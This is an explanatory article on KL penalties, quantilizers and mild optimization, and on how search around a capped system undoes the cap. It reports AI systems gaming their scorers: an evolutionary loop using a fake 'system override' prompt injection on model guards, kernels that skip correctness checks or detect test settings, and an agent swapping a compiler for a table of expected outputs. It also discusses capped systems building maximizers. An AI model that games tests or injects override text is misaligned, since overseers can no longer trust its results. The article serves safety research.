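To train a language model on human preferences, developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to score well on it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the KL penalty keeps the language model close to the kind of answers the reward model learned from. Without the penalty, training can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

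*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes the usual setup, in which the model is rewarded once, at the end of an answer, but penalized on every token in proportion to the log ratio of the two models' probabilities for it. Both books present the penalty as a normal part of this kind of training, so developers have not abandoned it there. However, the penalty does not fully prevent reward hacking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models hacked a judge model in similar ways at every penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.1.

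### Why reasoning teams dropped it

In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model trained largely on problems whose answers a program can check. Its training algorithm, GRPO, included a KL penalty. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value of β in such training.

Several other teams that tried to reproduce R1 left the penalty out. *DAPO* (2025), from researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, explains that training on human preferences aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from the original. A model that learns to reason at length may have to move a long way, so the researchers judged that "this restriction is not necessary." They also replaced the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer, because reward models are prone to hacking.

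DAPO scored 50 on AIME 2024, a US school mathematics competition, compared with 30 for a basic version of GRPO. The researchers attribute the 20-point gain to five changes other than removing the KL penalty, and they did not test the effect of removing it.

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters without a KL penalty. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and argued that such a minimal design "leaves no room for potential reward hacking." In an ablation, a test that changes one part of the training at a time, they found that the penalty limited how long the model's answers grew, which left it less room to reason.

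The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a more direct test. Skywork's developers trained a seven-billion-parameter model at β = 0.001, then continued from the same point with and without the penalty. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, the model's divergence from the reference model quickly fell toward zero with the penalty, and its AIME score levelled off. The penalty was undoing what the model had learned in the first stage, so the developers dropped it. The survey also lists Dr. GRPO, SRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo as projects that did without the penalty.

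### How much performance the penalty cost

Other experiments found little difference. In *Self-Aligned Reward*, Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B with three different rewards and measured its average accuracy on five sets of math problems. Before this training, the model scored 41.5%.

| Reward used in training | With penalty (β = 0.001) | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 53.4% | 54.0% |
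| Correct answers, with a bonus for brevity | 52.6% | 52.8% |
| Correct answers, with a bonus for staying close to the question | 54.1% | 53.3% |

Removing the penalty changed accuracy by less than one point in each case, and in one case lowered it. *Echo Chamber* (2025) also reports similar results with no penalty (β = 0) and with β = 0.001, for models with 150 million parameters.

In theory, a penalty of this size should cost almost nothing when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reference model succeeds with probability p, the best policy under the penalty succeeds with probability

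p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

At β = 0.04, e^(1/β) is about 72 billion. Even on a problem that the reference model solves once in a million attempts, the best policy would succeed more than 99.99% of the time.

Real training does not reach that ideal policy. A model that learns to reason in a new style also changes many tokens that don't affect whether the answer is right, and the penalty counts all of those changes. If the average log ratio is only 0.01 per token, the divergence over 10,000 tokens is 100, and the penalty at β = 0.04 is 4, four times the reward for a correct answer. This supports DAPO's argument that a cap suited to short replies can be too tight for long reasoning.

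At β = 0.001, the penalty for the same drift is only 0.1, so Skywork's result probably has another cause. One possible cause is how its developers calculated the penalty. They added an estimate called K3 directly to the training loss, as GRPO does. On fresh samples, this term has the same gradient as the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the trained one. The term therefore discourages the model from becoming less likely to write anything the reference model would have written, including its mistakes.

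*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared this method with calculations that give the correct gradient, by training a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics at β = 0.1. Models trained with the correct gradient did better on mathematics and on other tasks. Some teams may therefore have rejected the penalty partly because they had implemented it incorrectly.

### Teams that kept the penalty

Zhang and colleagues name two projects, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, that kept the penalty and still reported substantial improvements. Strong results were therefore possible with or without the penalty, but the projects differed in too many other ways to isolate its effect.

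Some teams have kept the KL penalty because training was unstable without it, which is a separate problem from models exploiting loopholes in the reward. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes training a trillion-parameter model by reinforcement learning alone. In a test on a smaller model without the penalty, the probabilities calculated by the training software drifted from those calculated by the software that generated the answers, and the reward crashed. With the penalty, training stayed stable.

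*CatalyticMLLM* (2026) describes a model for catalyst research that was trained with a KL penalty to prevent "exploitative outputs" as well as damage to the model's language and formatting.

The penalty can also improve results when the reward is unreliable. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) describes an experiment that rewarded a model for its confidence in its own answers instead of checking them. Moderate penalties gave the best accuracy.

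### Loosening the cap by moving the reference model

A developer can also loosen the cap without changing β by periodically replacing the reference model with a current copy of the model being trained. The penalty then measures only the drift since the last replacement.

The best policy under a KL penalty with coefficient β multiplies each output's base probability by exp(score/β) and rescales. If that policy becomes the new reference model, a second round of training multiplies the probabilities by the same factor again. After i rounds the total factor is exp(i × score/β), the same as after a single round with a coefficient of β/i.

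Suppose a loophole comes up once in 100,000 draws and outscores every other answer by 2.5 × β. The best policy uses it about once in 8,200 draws after one round and 18% of the time after four. By then, the policy's divergence is only about 0.27 from the latest reference model but 1.6 from the original, so β and the current divergence don't show how far the model has moved. A quantilizer loosens even faster if its own output becomes its next base distribution. Ten rounds at q = 0.5 amount to a single round at q of about 0.001.

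Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues give this β/i result in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), and note that other researchers first proposed resets to stop the penalty from dominating the reward. They then tested whether resets do anything that a weaker penalty would not. They trained models to summarize online posts and used a separate, fixed reward model as the standard of true quality. They report how often this reward model preferred the trained model's summary to a reference summary.

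| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Ackermann and colleagues also varied β for Pythia 1B while keeping the reference model fixed, and no value matched the true quality that resets achieved. The equivalence with β/i holds only for the ideal final policy, and the result of real training also depends on the path taken. They found that when training continued after the reward had levelled off, the model settled where small changes to its weights barely affected the score. The reward model was also more accurate there, so the next round had a better starting point.

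Moving the reference model therefore loosened the formal cap and still improved true quality. But resets required many more training steps. They also did worse than an ordinary KL penalty for two of the three sizes of Qwen2.5 that the researchers trained to follow general instructions, and only slightly better for the third.

DAPO loosened clipping, a limit that most training algorithms of its type apply to each update. Once an update has raised a token's probability by a set percentage, clipping removes the incentive to raise it further. The usual limit is 20%, so the incentive for a token with a probability of 1% ends at 1.2%. DAPO raised the upper limit to 28% so that rare tokens could become common faster, and this change added two points on AIME. The limit is measured from a new reference point at each update, so clipping slows drift but doesn't cap the total. A rare token whose probability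 rises by the full limit each time becomes 10,000 times as likely after about 51 updates at 20%, or 38 at 28%.

### Whether models exploited checkable rewards

The case for dropping the penalty relied on the belief that a model can find little to exploit in a program that checks its answers. Some teams selected or rewrote problems to make this true. Hu and colleagues excluded multiple-choice questions and proofs, which their checker could not assess reliably. The DAPO researchers rewrote problems so that every answer was a whole number. A model can still reach the right number by faulty reasoning, but it has few ways to fool such a checker.

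Small additions to the reward can bring the problem back. Skywork's developers at first cut off answers at about 8,000 tokens, and around 40% of answers ran over. In one test, they excluded the unfinished answers from training so that these would not count as failures. Accuracy on finished answers rose, but the share of unfinished answers grew and overall accuracy fell. The model could now avoid being marked wrong by running past the limit, which the developers called a form of reward hacking.

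Ackermann and colleagues describe two milder cases. When they rewarded both correct answers and correct formatting, a small model concentrated on formatting, which was easier, and accuracy suffered. In another test, they rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for correct answers on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Over the first 250 steps of unregularized training, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 87.9% on the easiest fifth of problems but fell from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest fifth. They call this reward hacking too, but the label is doubtful, because the correct answers the model lost would also have earned reward.

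Using a language model as the checker was much riskier. Ackermann and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. In one condition a rule checked the answer, and in the other a small language model graded it after being given the true answer. The figures show real accuracy on test problems.

| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
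|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |

Whether the penalty was worth keeping depended on how answers to the same problems were checked. When the rule checked them, removing the penalty raised the smaller model's accuracy by eight points and made almost no difference for the larger model. When the judge checked them, the larger model lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems if it trained without the penalty. The researchers saw models fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags.

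Programming tasks also have checkable rewards, and models have repeatedly exploited them, for example by copying fixes from a repository's version history. The 2025 MiMo model was trained without the KL penalty. By the time of *MiMo-V2.6*, its developers needed their hack agent to find exploits. The belief that there was little to exploit was reasonable for math problems with whole-number answers, but not for software.

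### What the penalty protects when the reward is pass or fail

A pass-or-fail reward gives an honest solution and an undetected loophole the same score. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that without the KL penalty, all policies whose answers always pass are equally good. One such policy might give the same answer every time, and the reward doesn't rule out a policy that always uses the loophole.

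As β falls toward zero, the best policy under a KL penalty approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with all its failing answers removed and the relative frequencies of the others unchanged. A quantilizer produces the same model when q equals the reference model's success rate, so the k/q guarantee applies to the filtered model. Loopholes keep their original share of the passing answers, as in the multiplication experiment.

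Even a tiny penalty would therefore give real protection with almost no loss of performance if a neural network could reproduce the filtered model exactly, but Dymetman argues that it usually cannot. As β falls, training favours policies that pass slightly more often over those that stay closer to the filtered model, and tends to concentrate on a few passing answers. A team that went from β = 0.001 to zero may have given up little protection, because the limit was already very loose.

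### How much the removals show

These decisions show that developers will quickly remove a limit when they think it holds back results. DAPO and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* appeared within about two months of R1. Most of the tests that informed the debate measured accuracy and answer length, not harm, so they could show how much the penalty reduced performance but not what harm it prevented.

The teams that dropped the KL penalty had a specific reason to think it unnecessary, and many were releasing research models for mathematics, where a wrong answer does little damage. Developers kept it when training with learned reward models, where the risk of hacking was well known. They also tended to regard it as a way to keep training stable, so removing it was not a deliberate decision to accept more danger. Their choices therefore don't show that developers will remove every cap that reduces performance.

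Developers have since trained models without the KL penalty in medicine, where errors matter more. In *HuatuoGPT-3*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe openly released medical models whose training objective has no KL term. They also avoid tying the model to old answers from a stronger teacher. The model trains partly on the teacher's answers, but the method discards each answer once the model can match it, because keeping it would hold back further improvement. The medical application was not enough to make the developers keep the penalty, although this does not show that the models are unsafe.

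There is little public evidence about the largest companies. Ackermann and colleagues report that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the penalty while those of Kimi kept it for stability, but all three are open-model projects. Closed developers seldom publish such settings, and the DAPO researchers complained that the makers of leading reasoning models had concealed key training details. Dropping the penalty may be less common than the public record suggests, since open teams often compete on benchmark scores, or more common, since closed companies face similar pressure.

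Developers may also replace the KL penalty with something that works better. Ackermann and colleagues tested a different penalty, which steers training toward solutions whose score barely changes when the model's weights change slightly. In the GSM8K tests it beat both the KL penalty and unpenalized training, and the larger model reached 75.7% accuracy under the rule and 67.8% under the judge. In such cases, a developer would lose no performance by adopting it. But it does not limit how far a model may move from its starting point, and the researchers warn that it could favour a loophole whose high score is equally insensitive to small weight changes.

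## How extra search around a capped system undoes the cap

A cap usually applies to a single call, such as one answer from a model or one choice by an agent. But users usually make several calls, compare the results and build on the best one, and many now have a program do this. This adds selection that the cap does not limit, so the final results can be strongly optimized even if every call is tightly capped.

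### Keeping the best of many calls

Suppose a user calls a quantilizer m times and keeps the result that scores best. This is best-of-n with a quantilizer in place of the base model. Each call produces action a with probability at most D(a)/q, so adding up the m chances gives

probability of ending up with a ≤ m × D(a)/q.

A single quantilizer set at q/m has the same ceiling on average hidden loss. With q = 0.01 and m = 100, the effective setting is 0.0001, and the ceiling rises from 100k to 10,000k.

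The top-scoring loophole in the earlier worked example came up once in 100,000 base draws, so a quantilizer at q = 0.01 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning it on each call. A user who makes 100 calls and keeps the best result gets it 9.5% of the time, compared with 10% for a single call at q = 0.0001.

The bound holds however the user chooses among the results, so the user's score does not have to match the one inside the quantilizer. The operator can't fix the problem by raising q. To hold 100 calls to an effective setting of 0.01, the operator would have to set q to 1, which is plain imitation, and beyond 100 calls even imitation allows more selection than that. The operator could return the same answer whenever a user repeats a request, but rewording the request would probably produce a fresh draw.

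### Capping each step of a plan

The earlier point about two separately quantilized decisions extends to plans of any length. The agent can make each step up to 1/q times as likely, and these factors multiply, so for a plan of T steps

probability of the plan ≤ D(plan) × (1/q)^T.

Over five steps at q = 0.1, the agent can become up to 100,000 times as likely as people to complete a harmful plan. It reaches this limit if the plan needs five steps, each of which one person in ten would take at that point, and each step ranks first among the agent's options. The agent then always completes a plan that people would complete once in 100,000 tries.

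The same multiplication makes long tasks possible. If those five steps are the right way to do a difficult job, the agent succeeds every time, whereas a quantilizer that chose among whole plans at q = 0.1 would succeed once in 10,000 tries. To keep the total factor for a five-step plan at ten, the operator would have to set q at about 0.63 for each step. For 100 steps, q would have to be about 0.98, and the agent would do little more than imitate.

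These effects are easy to add up in bits of selection. Keeping the best of m calls adds log2(m) bits to the cap's own log2(1/q), and each further step adds more.

| Arrangement | Largest factor over the base distribution | Bits of selection |
|---|---|---|
| One call at q = 0.01 | 100 | 6.6 |
| Best of 100 calls at q = 0.01 | 10,000 | 13.3 |
| Five steps at q = 0.1 | 100,000 | 16.6 |
| Best of four calls at each of five steps, q = 0.1 | 102 million | 26.6 |

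### Capping a whole policy

A design called quantilal control applies the cap to everything an agent does over a run. It assumes that the agent moves between a finite number of situations with known probabilities, that any situation may carry unknown harm, and that total harm is the sum over all the situations the agent passes through. The proof of the k/q bound is the same as before, except that it uses the expected number of visits to each situation instead of the probability of each action. If the agent visits no situation more than 1/q times as often as the base policy does, its average total harm is at most k/q, where k is now the base policy's average total harm.

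For example, if the base policy opens a company's payments system once in 1,000 runs on average, a policy capped at q = 0.1 opens it at most once in 100 runs, whether a run has five steps or 500. The best policy under this limit can choose each action from the current situation alone. A computer can find that policy in time polynomial in the size of the problem, so capping the whole policy is not fundamentally harder here than ordinary optimization.

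The protection depends on what counts as a situation. In the earlier example of a market crash caused by many ordinary trades, no single trade causes the harm, so the limit on visits doesn't prevent it. The designer can include past trades in the description of each situation, but the number of situations then grows very quickly. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 100,000 five-step histories. Limiting every complete history also amounts to capping whole plans, which reduces performance on long tasks.

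An operator could instead give each job a budget of, say, ten bits and count every selection against it. Either method covers only the search that the operator runs or can see. A user who runs a capped policy 100 times and keeps the best run raises the ceiling another hundredfold. A provider who counts calls may not be able to tell whether 100 calls are separate questions or one search.

### How users add search

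Ordinary retrying adds little selection, only about two bits on the software tasks discussed earlier. Automated tools can add much more.

Many AI products have an effort setting that controls how long a model works. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) measured how this setting affects agents that redesign learning algorithms. Raising OpenAI's Codex agent from the lowest effort to the highest increased the median number of evaluations in a four-hour run from 4 to 16, the median output from 11,000 tokens to 109,000, and the median cost per task from $1.69 to $34.60. Across the benchmark, the share of submissions that changed the learning algorithm itself rose from 8% to 64%. If the evaluations were independent draws, quadrupling them would loosen the cap fourfold. Agents learn from each result, so the real effect may be larger. The benchmark did not measure whether the extra attempts led to more reward hacking.

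Evolutionary programs undo the cap the most. They use a language model to generate candidates, score them automatically, and give the best ones back to the model to build on. If each round produces n candidates and the best becomes the next starting point, R rounds can make a given chain of edits up to n^R times as likely as it would be if the survivors were chosen at random. With four candidates a round, ten rounds can make it up to about a million times as likely.

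Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works this way. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried it on 67 math problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of them and matched it for 36. Gómez-Serrano says the team got each of these results in a day or two, where an expert might have needed a few months.

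AlphaEvolve usually evolves programs that search for a solution. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and may examine millions of candidates. A cap on the language model's output would limit which search program the model writes, but not how many candidates that program examines.

Extra search can also partly replace a better model. On one problem about inequalities, Georgiev and colleagues found that a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as a model that cost 15 to 30 times as much per token. Running the cheap model many times was the most economical way to beat the published record, and it cost a few dollars in total. But on a harder problem, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions. Someone with access only to a weak or tightly capped model can therefore make up some, but not always all, of the difference with more calls.

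### Loops that exploited their own scorers

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem. Some scorers checked a condition, such as a function being positive everywhere, only at selected points, so a candidate could pass while breaking the condition between them.

Other flaws came from using cheap language models in the test. In one game, the evolved program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It could pay a fee to question a model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. The loop eventually found phrasings that made this model reveal the formula, and the ranking of the best programs then depended on how quickly they triggered the leak. The researchers then restricted the model's answers to "yes" or "no". This stopped the leak, but the cheap model's answers were often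 wrong.

In a second game, the program questioned three guards to find a $110 prize. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and one told the truth only about a particular door. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found a logically perfect strategy, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood the convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised this to $94. AlphaEvolve then switched to prompt injection, which means inserting text that overrides a model's instructions. A fake "system override" that ordered every guard to tell the truth earned the full $110. The researchers could follow the change of approach because the underlying model had explained it in code comments.

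The mathematicians blocked other exploits in advance. When AlphaEvolve looked for cylinders that all touch one another, the scorer counted only contacts inside a fixed cube, because the search could otherwise have used nearly parallel cylinders to exploit rounding errors far away. For a problem about points in the plane, the scorer gave minus infinity to any arrangement with points too close together. These safeguards depended on the mathematicians guessing where the search would go wrong.

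The Japanese company Sakana AI had a more public failure. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, February 2025) presented an evolutionary system that writes faster kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. The system drew four proposals at a time from a group of language models, tested them for correctness and speed, and showed the models up to five earlier kernels in order of speed. The researchers reported kernels at least as fast as the standard ones for 186 of the 250 tasks in KernelBench, a public benchmark.

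Some of the results were false because the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. In an exploit of this type described in Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, the evaluation reads a kernel's output from memory that the reference program has just used, so a kernel that does nothing appears to produce the right answer very quickly.

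Lange and colleagues had checked their top kernels on a range of inputs and looked for trivial code, but a Twitter user found the problem by testing the published kernels. The company then strengthened its evaluation code. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), on the website Hackster, it also admitted in a statement that the system might still be cheating. Publishing the kernels made the discovery possible. A company that used such a system only internally would have had to find the flaw itself.

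Sakana's follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), gives examples of kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. It introduces a stricter benchmark and finds that more attempts lead to better speedups, so the company had good reason to fix the scorer and keep searching. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab warns that new exploits appear after each fix and are often harder to detect.

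### Does more search lead to more reward hacking?

Several experiments in 2026 compared the score that a loop optimized with results on tests not used in the loop. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, asked three frontier models to speed up kernels for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks. In each round the model proposed one revision, and the loop kept it if it scored better than the current version. Gallego then tested the final kernel on a setting not used in the search, such as a different problem size.

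The loops produced 53 kernels that were at least 5% faster on the measured settings. Of these, 37 were also faster on the hidden setting. Two of the other 16 were harmless failures, because the hidden setting left almost no room for improvement. Most of the remaining 14 detected the measured settings in some way and ran fast only on those.

| Task | Speed on measured settings | Speed on hidden setting |
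|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck (cryptography) | 8.14 times the original | 0.90 times |
| Carry-less multiplication | 2.10 times | 0.34 times |
| 3D Fourier transform | 2.95 times | 0.23 times |
| LogUp-GKR (cryptography) | 36.5 times | Wrong answers |

Four more kernels passed the hidden test only because the task description had accidentally revealed the hidden setting, and the models had written special code for it. When Gallego removed the setting from the description and reran the searches, the special code disappeared.

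Gallego attributes the gaming to selection pressure, since nobody told the models to game the test, but the experiment had no comparison group without selection. The shortcuts also can't have been rare. Counting the four extra cases, 18 of the 65 runs ended with a flawed winner. If every run had about ten rounds, as at least one did, the models must have proposed shortcuts in at least about 3% of rounds. Shortcuts this common can get past a cap even without a search loop around the capped system.

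Gallego also proves a limit on how much a score can overstate performance on fresh test cases. If the feedback in each of k rounds shows only which of two candidates did better on a pool of N test cases, the limit is roughly proportional to √(k/N). A program that recognizes individual test cases can reach it. Quadrupling the rounds can therefore double the overstatement, unless the pool of test cases also quadruples. Real loops usually return more detailed feedback, which allows a larger overstatement.

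Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tracked the effect of search step by step. Their agents built 30 large programs, from a parser to an operating system, using visible tests of individual features. Hidden tests then checked those features in combination. The researchers measured reward hacking as the gap between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests, although much of this gap comes from unfinished designs rather than deliberate exploits.

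More search did not close the gap. For Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, the typical gap started fairly small and grew in later steps, and the worst cases often got worse too. The typical gap was flatter when the search kept only the best candidate so far. A method that explored several branches gave the best hidden-test results with Codex but the largest gap with another agent, OpenCode. The choice of search method mattered less than the model's capability.

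Selection can favour a loophole, as it did in one run where Codex had to write a C compiler. An early candidate was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later candidate was a 2,900-line table of the expected output for each visible test. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. A user who had stopped at the earlier candidate would have had a partly working compiler.

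*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives indirect evidence. Exploit rates generally rose as tasks grew from two linked steps to seven, especially in models trained to reason mainly through reinforcement learning. The sharpest increase came at the fifth step, where the agent could no longer check its own work, so the kind of step may matter more than the number of steps. Models with broader safety training, such as the Claude 4.5 series, had exploit rates near zero.

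*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), by contrast, suggests that limiting honest attempts can make a loophole more attractive if it remains available. In its version of the word game Wordle, agents could guess the word honestly or use a planted loophole. Allowing fewer guesses made the game harder, and harder games mostly led to more hacking.

Automated search sometimes finds no exploit. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) used an optimizer to rewrite the instructions around a seven-billion-parameter model, without changing the model itself. On a set of simulated household tasks, tuning all four parts of the instructions together made no significant difference to the success rate (65.7% compared with 64.2%). Tuning only the part about self-correction raised it to 76.1%. One of the new rules was to open a closed container before taking something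 from it. On a simulated shopping site, where the score was easier to exploit, the optimizer found no change worth keeping. These searches used at most 64 trial runs, and the household tasks had an exact check for success, so the study tested much weaker selection than an evolutionary program applies.

### When the system adds the search itself

A capped system might also build a stronger optimizer without its user's help. Armstrong's 2011 argument about satisficers shows why their rule, which accepts any plan that meets a target, does not prevent this. If a satisficer has such a plan available, a maximizer with the same knowledge and resources would find that plan or a better one. The satisficer would therefore also meet its target by turning itself into a maximizer, provided that the change uses few resources. Its rule permits this option, though it does not favor it over other plans that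 meet the target.

In Yudkowsky's *Mild optimization*, a capped system can accept building a separate maximizer as a solution, without rewriting itself. It might do this with only modest effort, much as a person might build a machine to avoid tedious work. Extra optimization can also enter in smaller ways, since at many points in its reasoning an agent could take the highest-ranked option as easily as a random good one. The article calls satisficing consistent but not stable, because a satisficer approves of its own way of choosing but also of others.

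The risk that a satisficer will build a maximizer depends on how it picks among acceptable plans. If it tries simple plans first, the risk may be high, because "take the option with the highest score" is a very short instruction. If it draws plans from a base distribution of human behaviour, the risk is low as long as people rarely build maximizers for such jobs.

A quantilizer always has this second kind of protection, because building a maximizer is an action like any other, with the same ceiling on its probability, D(a)/q. If people would build one once in ten million tries, a quantilizer at q = 0.01 does so at most once in 100,000. The limit gets weaker if the quantilizer can split the work into separate steps, because five ordinary-looking pieces of code could add up to an optimizer.

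The protection also depends on the base distribution. Programmers often write search programs, to plan delivery routes or tune a model's settings, so a quantilizer that imitates programmers will often write them too. These programs are usually harmless when they only look for a better arrangement of points, but more dangerous when their output leads directly to actions in the world. *Mild optimization* suggests that a cap should count the optimizing power of anything the system builds, and treats finding such a rule as the main unsolved part of the problem. It also describes the problem as hard to demonstrate in current machine learning. AlphaEvolve now offers a limited example, since its language model routinely writes programs that search far more candidates than the model does.

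### When a reliable scorer makes search safe

Many users would reply that outside search is useful and that bad scoring should be fixed with a better scorer. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) takes this view of mathematical searches with AlphaEvolve. Once the checker is correct, the search can try anything from fixed patterns to random changes, because bad candidates get low scores. People still have to design a score that reflects the mathematics they care about. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) collects open problems that suit this approach because their solutions are hard to find but a program can check them.

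How reliable the checker must be depends on how hard the task is. Suppose a search continues until some candidate passes. Let p be the chance that a single draw is a correct solution, and f the chance that it is a wrong one that passes anyway. The share of accepted results that are wrong is

f / (p + f).

When f is one in 100,000 and the model solves a task one time in ten, about one in 10,000 accepted results is wrong. That share rises to 9% if the model solves the task once in 10,000 draws, and to 91% if it solves it once in a million. A checker that works well on easy tasks can therefore fail on hard tasks, where users have the most reason to search. Neither q nor the number of calls appears in the formula, so a per-call cap no longer protects a user who keeps drawing until a result passes.

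Mathematicians can sometimes bring f close to zero. For example, AlphaEvolve found a construction for the finite field Kakeya problem, which asks for the smallest set containing a line in every direction. Another Google system, Deep Think, proved the construction correct, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form a computer could check completely. The full process worked in three dimensions, but the proofs in four and five dimensions relied on harder mathematics, and the researchers had to check them by hand.

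A cautious score is another option when an exact one is too difficult. For a puzzle about the largest object that fits through a corridor with two corners, Georgiev and colleagues estimated the volume of AlphaEvolve's best shape at 1.84 but claimed only 1.81, the part they could rigorously show would pass through.

Software tests are less reliable because they cover only a sample of the ways people will use a program. A hidden test helps if it cannot be predicted during the search. Gallego found that models could list every likely value of a standard setting and write special code for each, so passing a hidden test that uses one of those values proves little. No model wrote such code when the hidden test changed the statistical pattern of the data, although some kernels still did much worse on the new pattern. Adding visible tests had mixed results in *SpecBench*. Tests that combined features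 cut the gap for a database program from 35 percentage points to 9, but richer tests widened it by 25 points for the C compiler.

Checking a candidate must also be safe, as it is for mathematical constructions such as the Jacobian counterexample and for slow kernels in a test environment. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that resisting manipulation is especially hard when agents can run code or use the internet, because these tools may let an agent interfere with the test. For some decisions, no separate test exists. A trading firm can simulate a new strategy, but it learns the effect on a real market only by trading. If the firm gets 100 strategies from a capped system and picks the one with the highest simulated profit, the ceiling on average hidden loss is 100 times as high as for a single call, and the simulator's errors affect which strategy is picked.

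## Why competition favours looser caps, and what could hold them in place

People add search around a capped system because the next attempt might be better. The operator who sets the cap has the same reason to loosen it, and a stronger one if a rival has already loosened theirs.

### The temptation to optimize slightly more

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) proposed the method described earlier, which derives q from the measured reliability of the score. A commenter on the post said that developers using this method or ordinary quantilizers will always be tempted to let the agent optimize a little more. Each increase does little extra damage, so, on the commenter's account, developers will recognize the dangerous point only after they have passed it. The commenter offered this as a subject for further research, not as an objection, and thought developers would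 also need a way to coordinate on limits.

The heavy-tailed payoff used earlier, 3 × q^(−2/3), shows how this could happen. Suppose the average hidden loss per base draw, k, is 0.2 units and comes entirely from one top-scoring loophole, which turns up once in ten million base draws and does two million units of damage. At q = 0.001, the average payoff is 300 and the average hidden loss is 200. The net payoff is therefore 100, the highest that any value of q can give.

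Lowering q by 10% raises the payoff by about 22 and lowers the net result by only 0.4. If the operator keeps cutting q by 10% at a time, the twelfth cut makes the net result negative, even though the payoff has more than doubled. The operator sees the payoff but probably not the loss. After the twelfth cut, the loophole turns up about once in 2,800 uses, so someone who watches 1,000 uses still has a 70% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

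Gillen agreed with the commenter but saw a slight advantage in the new method. Its q is derived from theory, whereas the operator of an ordinary quantilizer picks q by hand, so developers may be less tempted to change it. Even so, the post acknowledges that the method will limit capabilities in a way that is "tempting to bypass". It also quotes an older warning that programmers might switch off an inconvenient safeguard in cases that seem safe, and that strong optimization would then find the flaws in their idea of what is safe.

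Deriving q lets outsiders repeat the calculation and gives a developer who wants a looser cap a legitimate way to get one, by improving the score. But it may also tempt developers to underestimate k. For the payoff above, the best setting is q = k³/8, so estimating k at 0.1 instead of 0.2 makes the cap eight times looser. Lenient labelling, or a sample that leaves out unusual jobs, could produce an error of that size without any change to the formula.

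### Which rivals a capped system loses to

In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes three ways one AI system can lose to another. A system is performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it costs no more to build and run, and date-competitive if it can be ready about as soon.

A capped system is most likely to lose customers on performance, and how many it loses depends on how buyers choose. Suppose two firms run quantilizers over the same model, one at q = 0.01 and the other at the looser q = 0.001, and a buyer takes whichever result scores higher. The looser system always draws from the top thousandth of the model's outputs. The tighter one does so one time in ten, and then has an even chance of scoring higher, so it wins only 5% of the time. This figure depends only on how the outputs rank, so it holds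 even when scores follow a bell curve and the tighter system's average is only 0.7 standard deviations lower. On a leaderboard, or in a contest with a single winner, a small loss of performance can therefore lose a firm nearly all its business. A buyer who only needs a good enough result might take either.

A tighter cap can be an advantage because it can take less compute. An operator who approximates a quantilizer by sampling needs about ten draws for q = 0.1 and about 1,000 for the looser cap of q = 0.001. The capped system still uses more compute per answer than a model that has learned in training to give such answers on the first draw.

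Adding a cap to an existing model takes little time, but deriving q from evidence takes longer because ruling out rare loopholes can require hundreds of thousands of labelled outcomes. A developer who collects them will finish later than one who guesses q.

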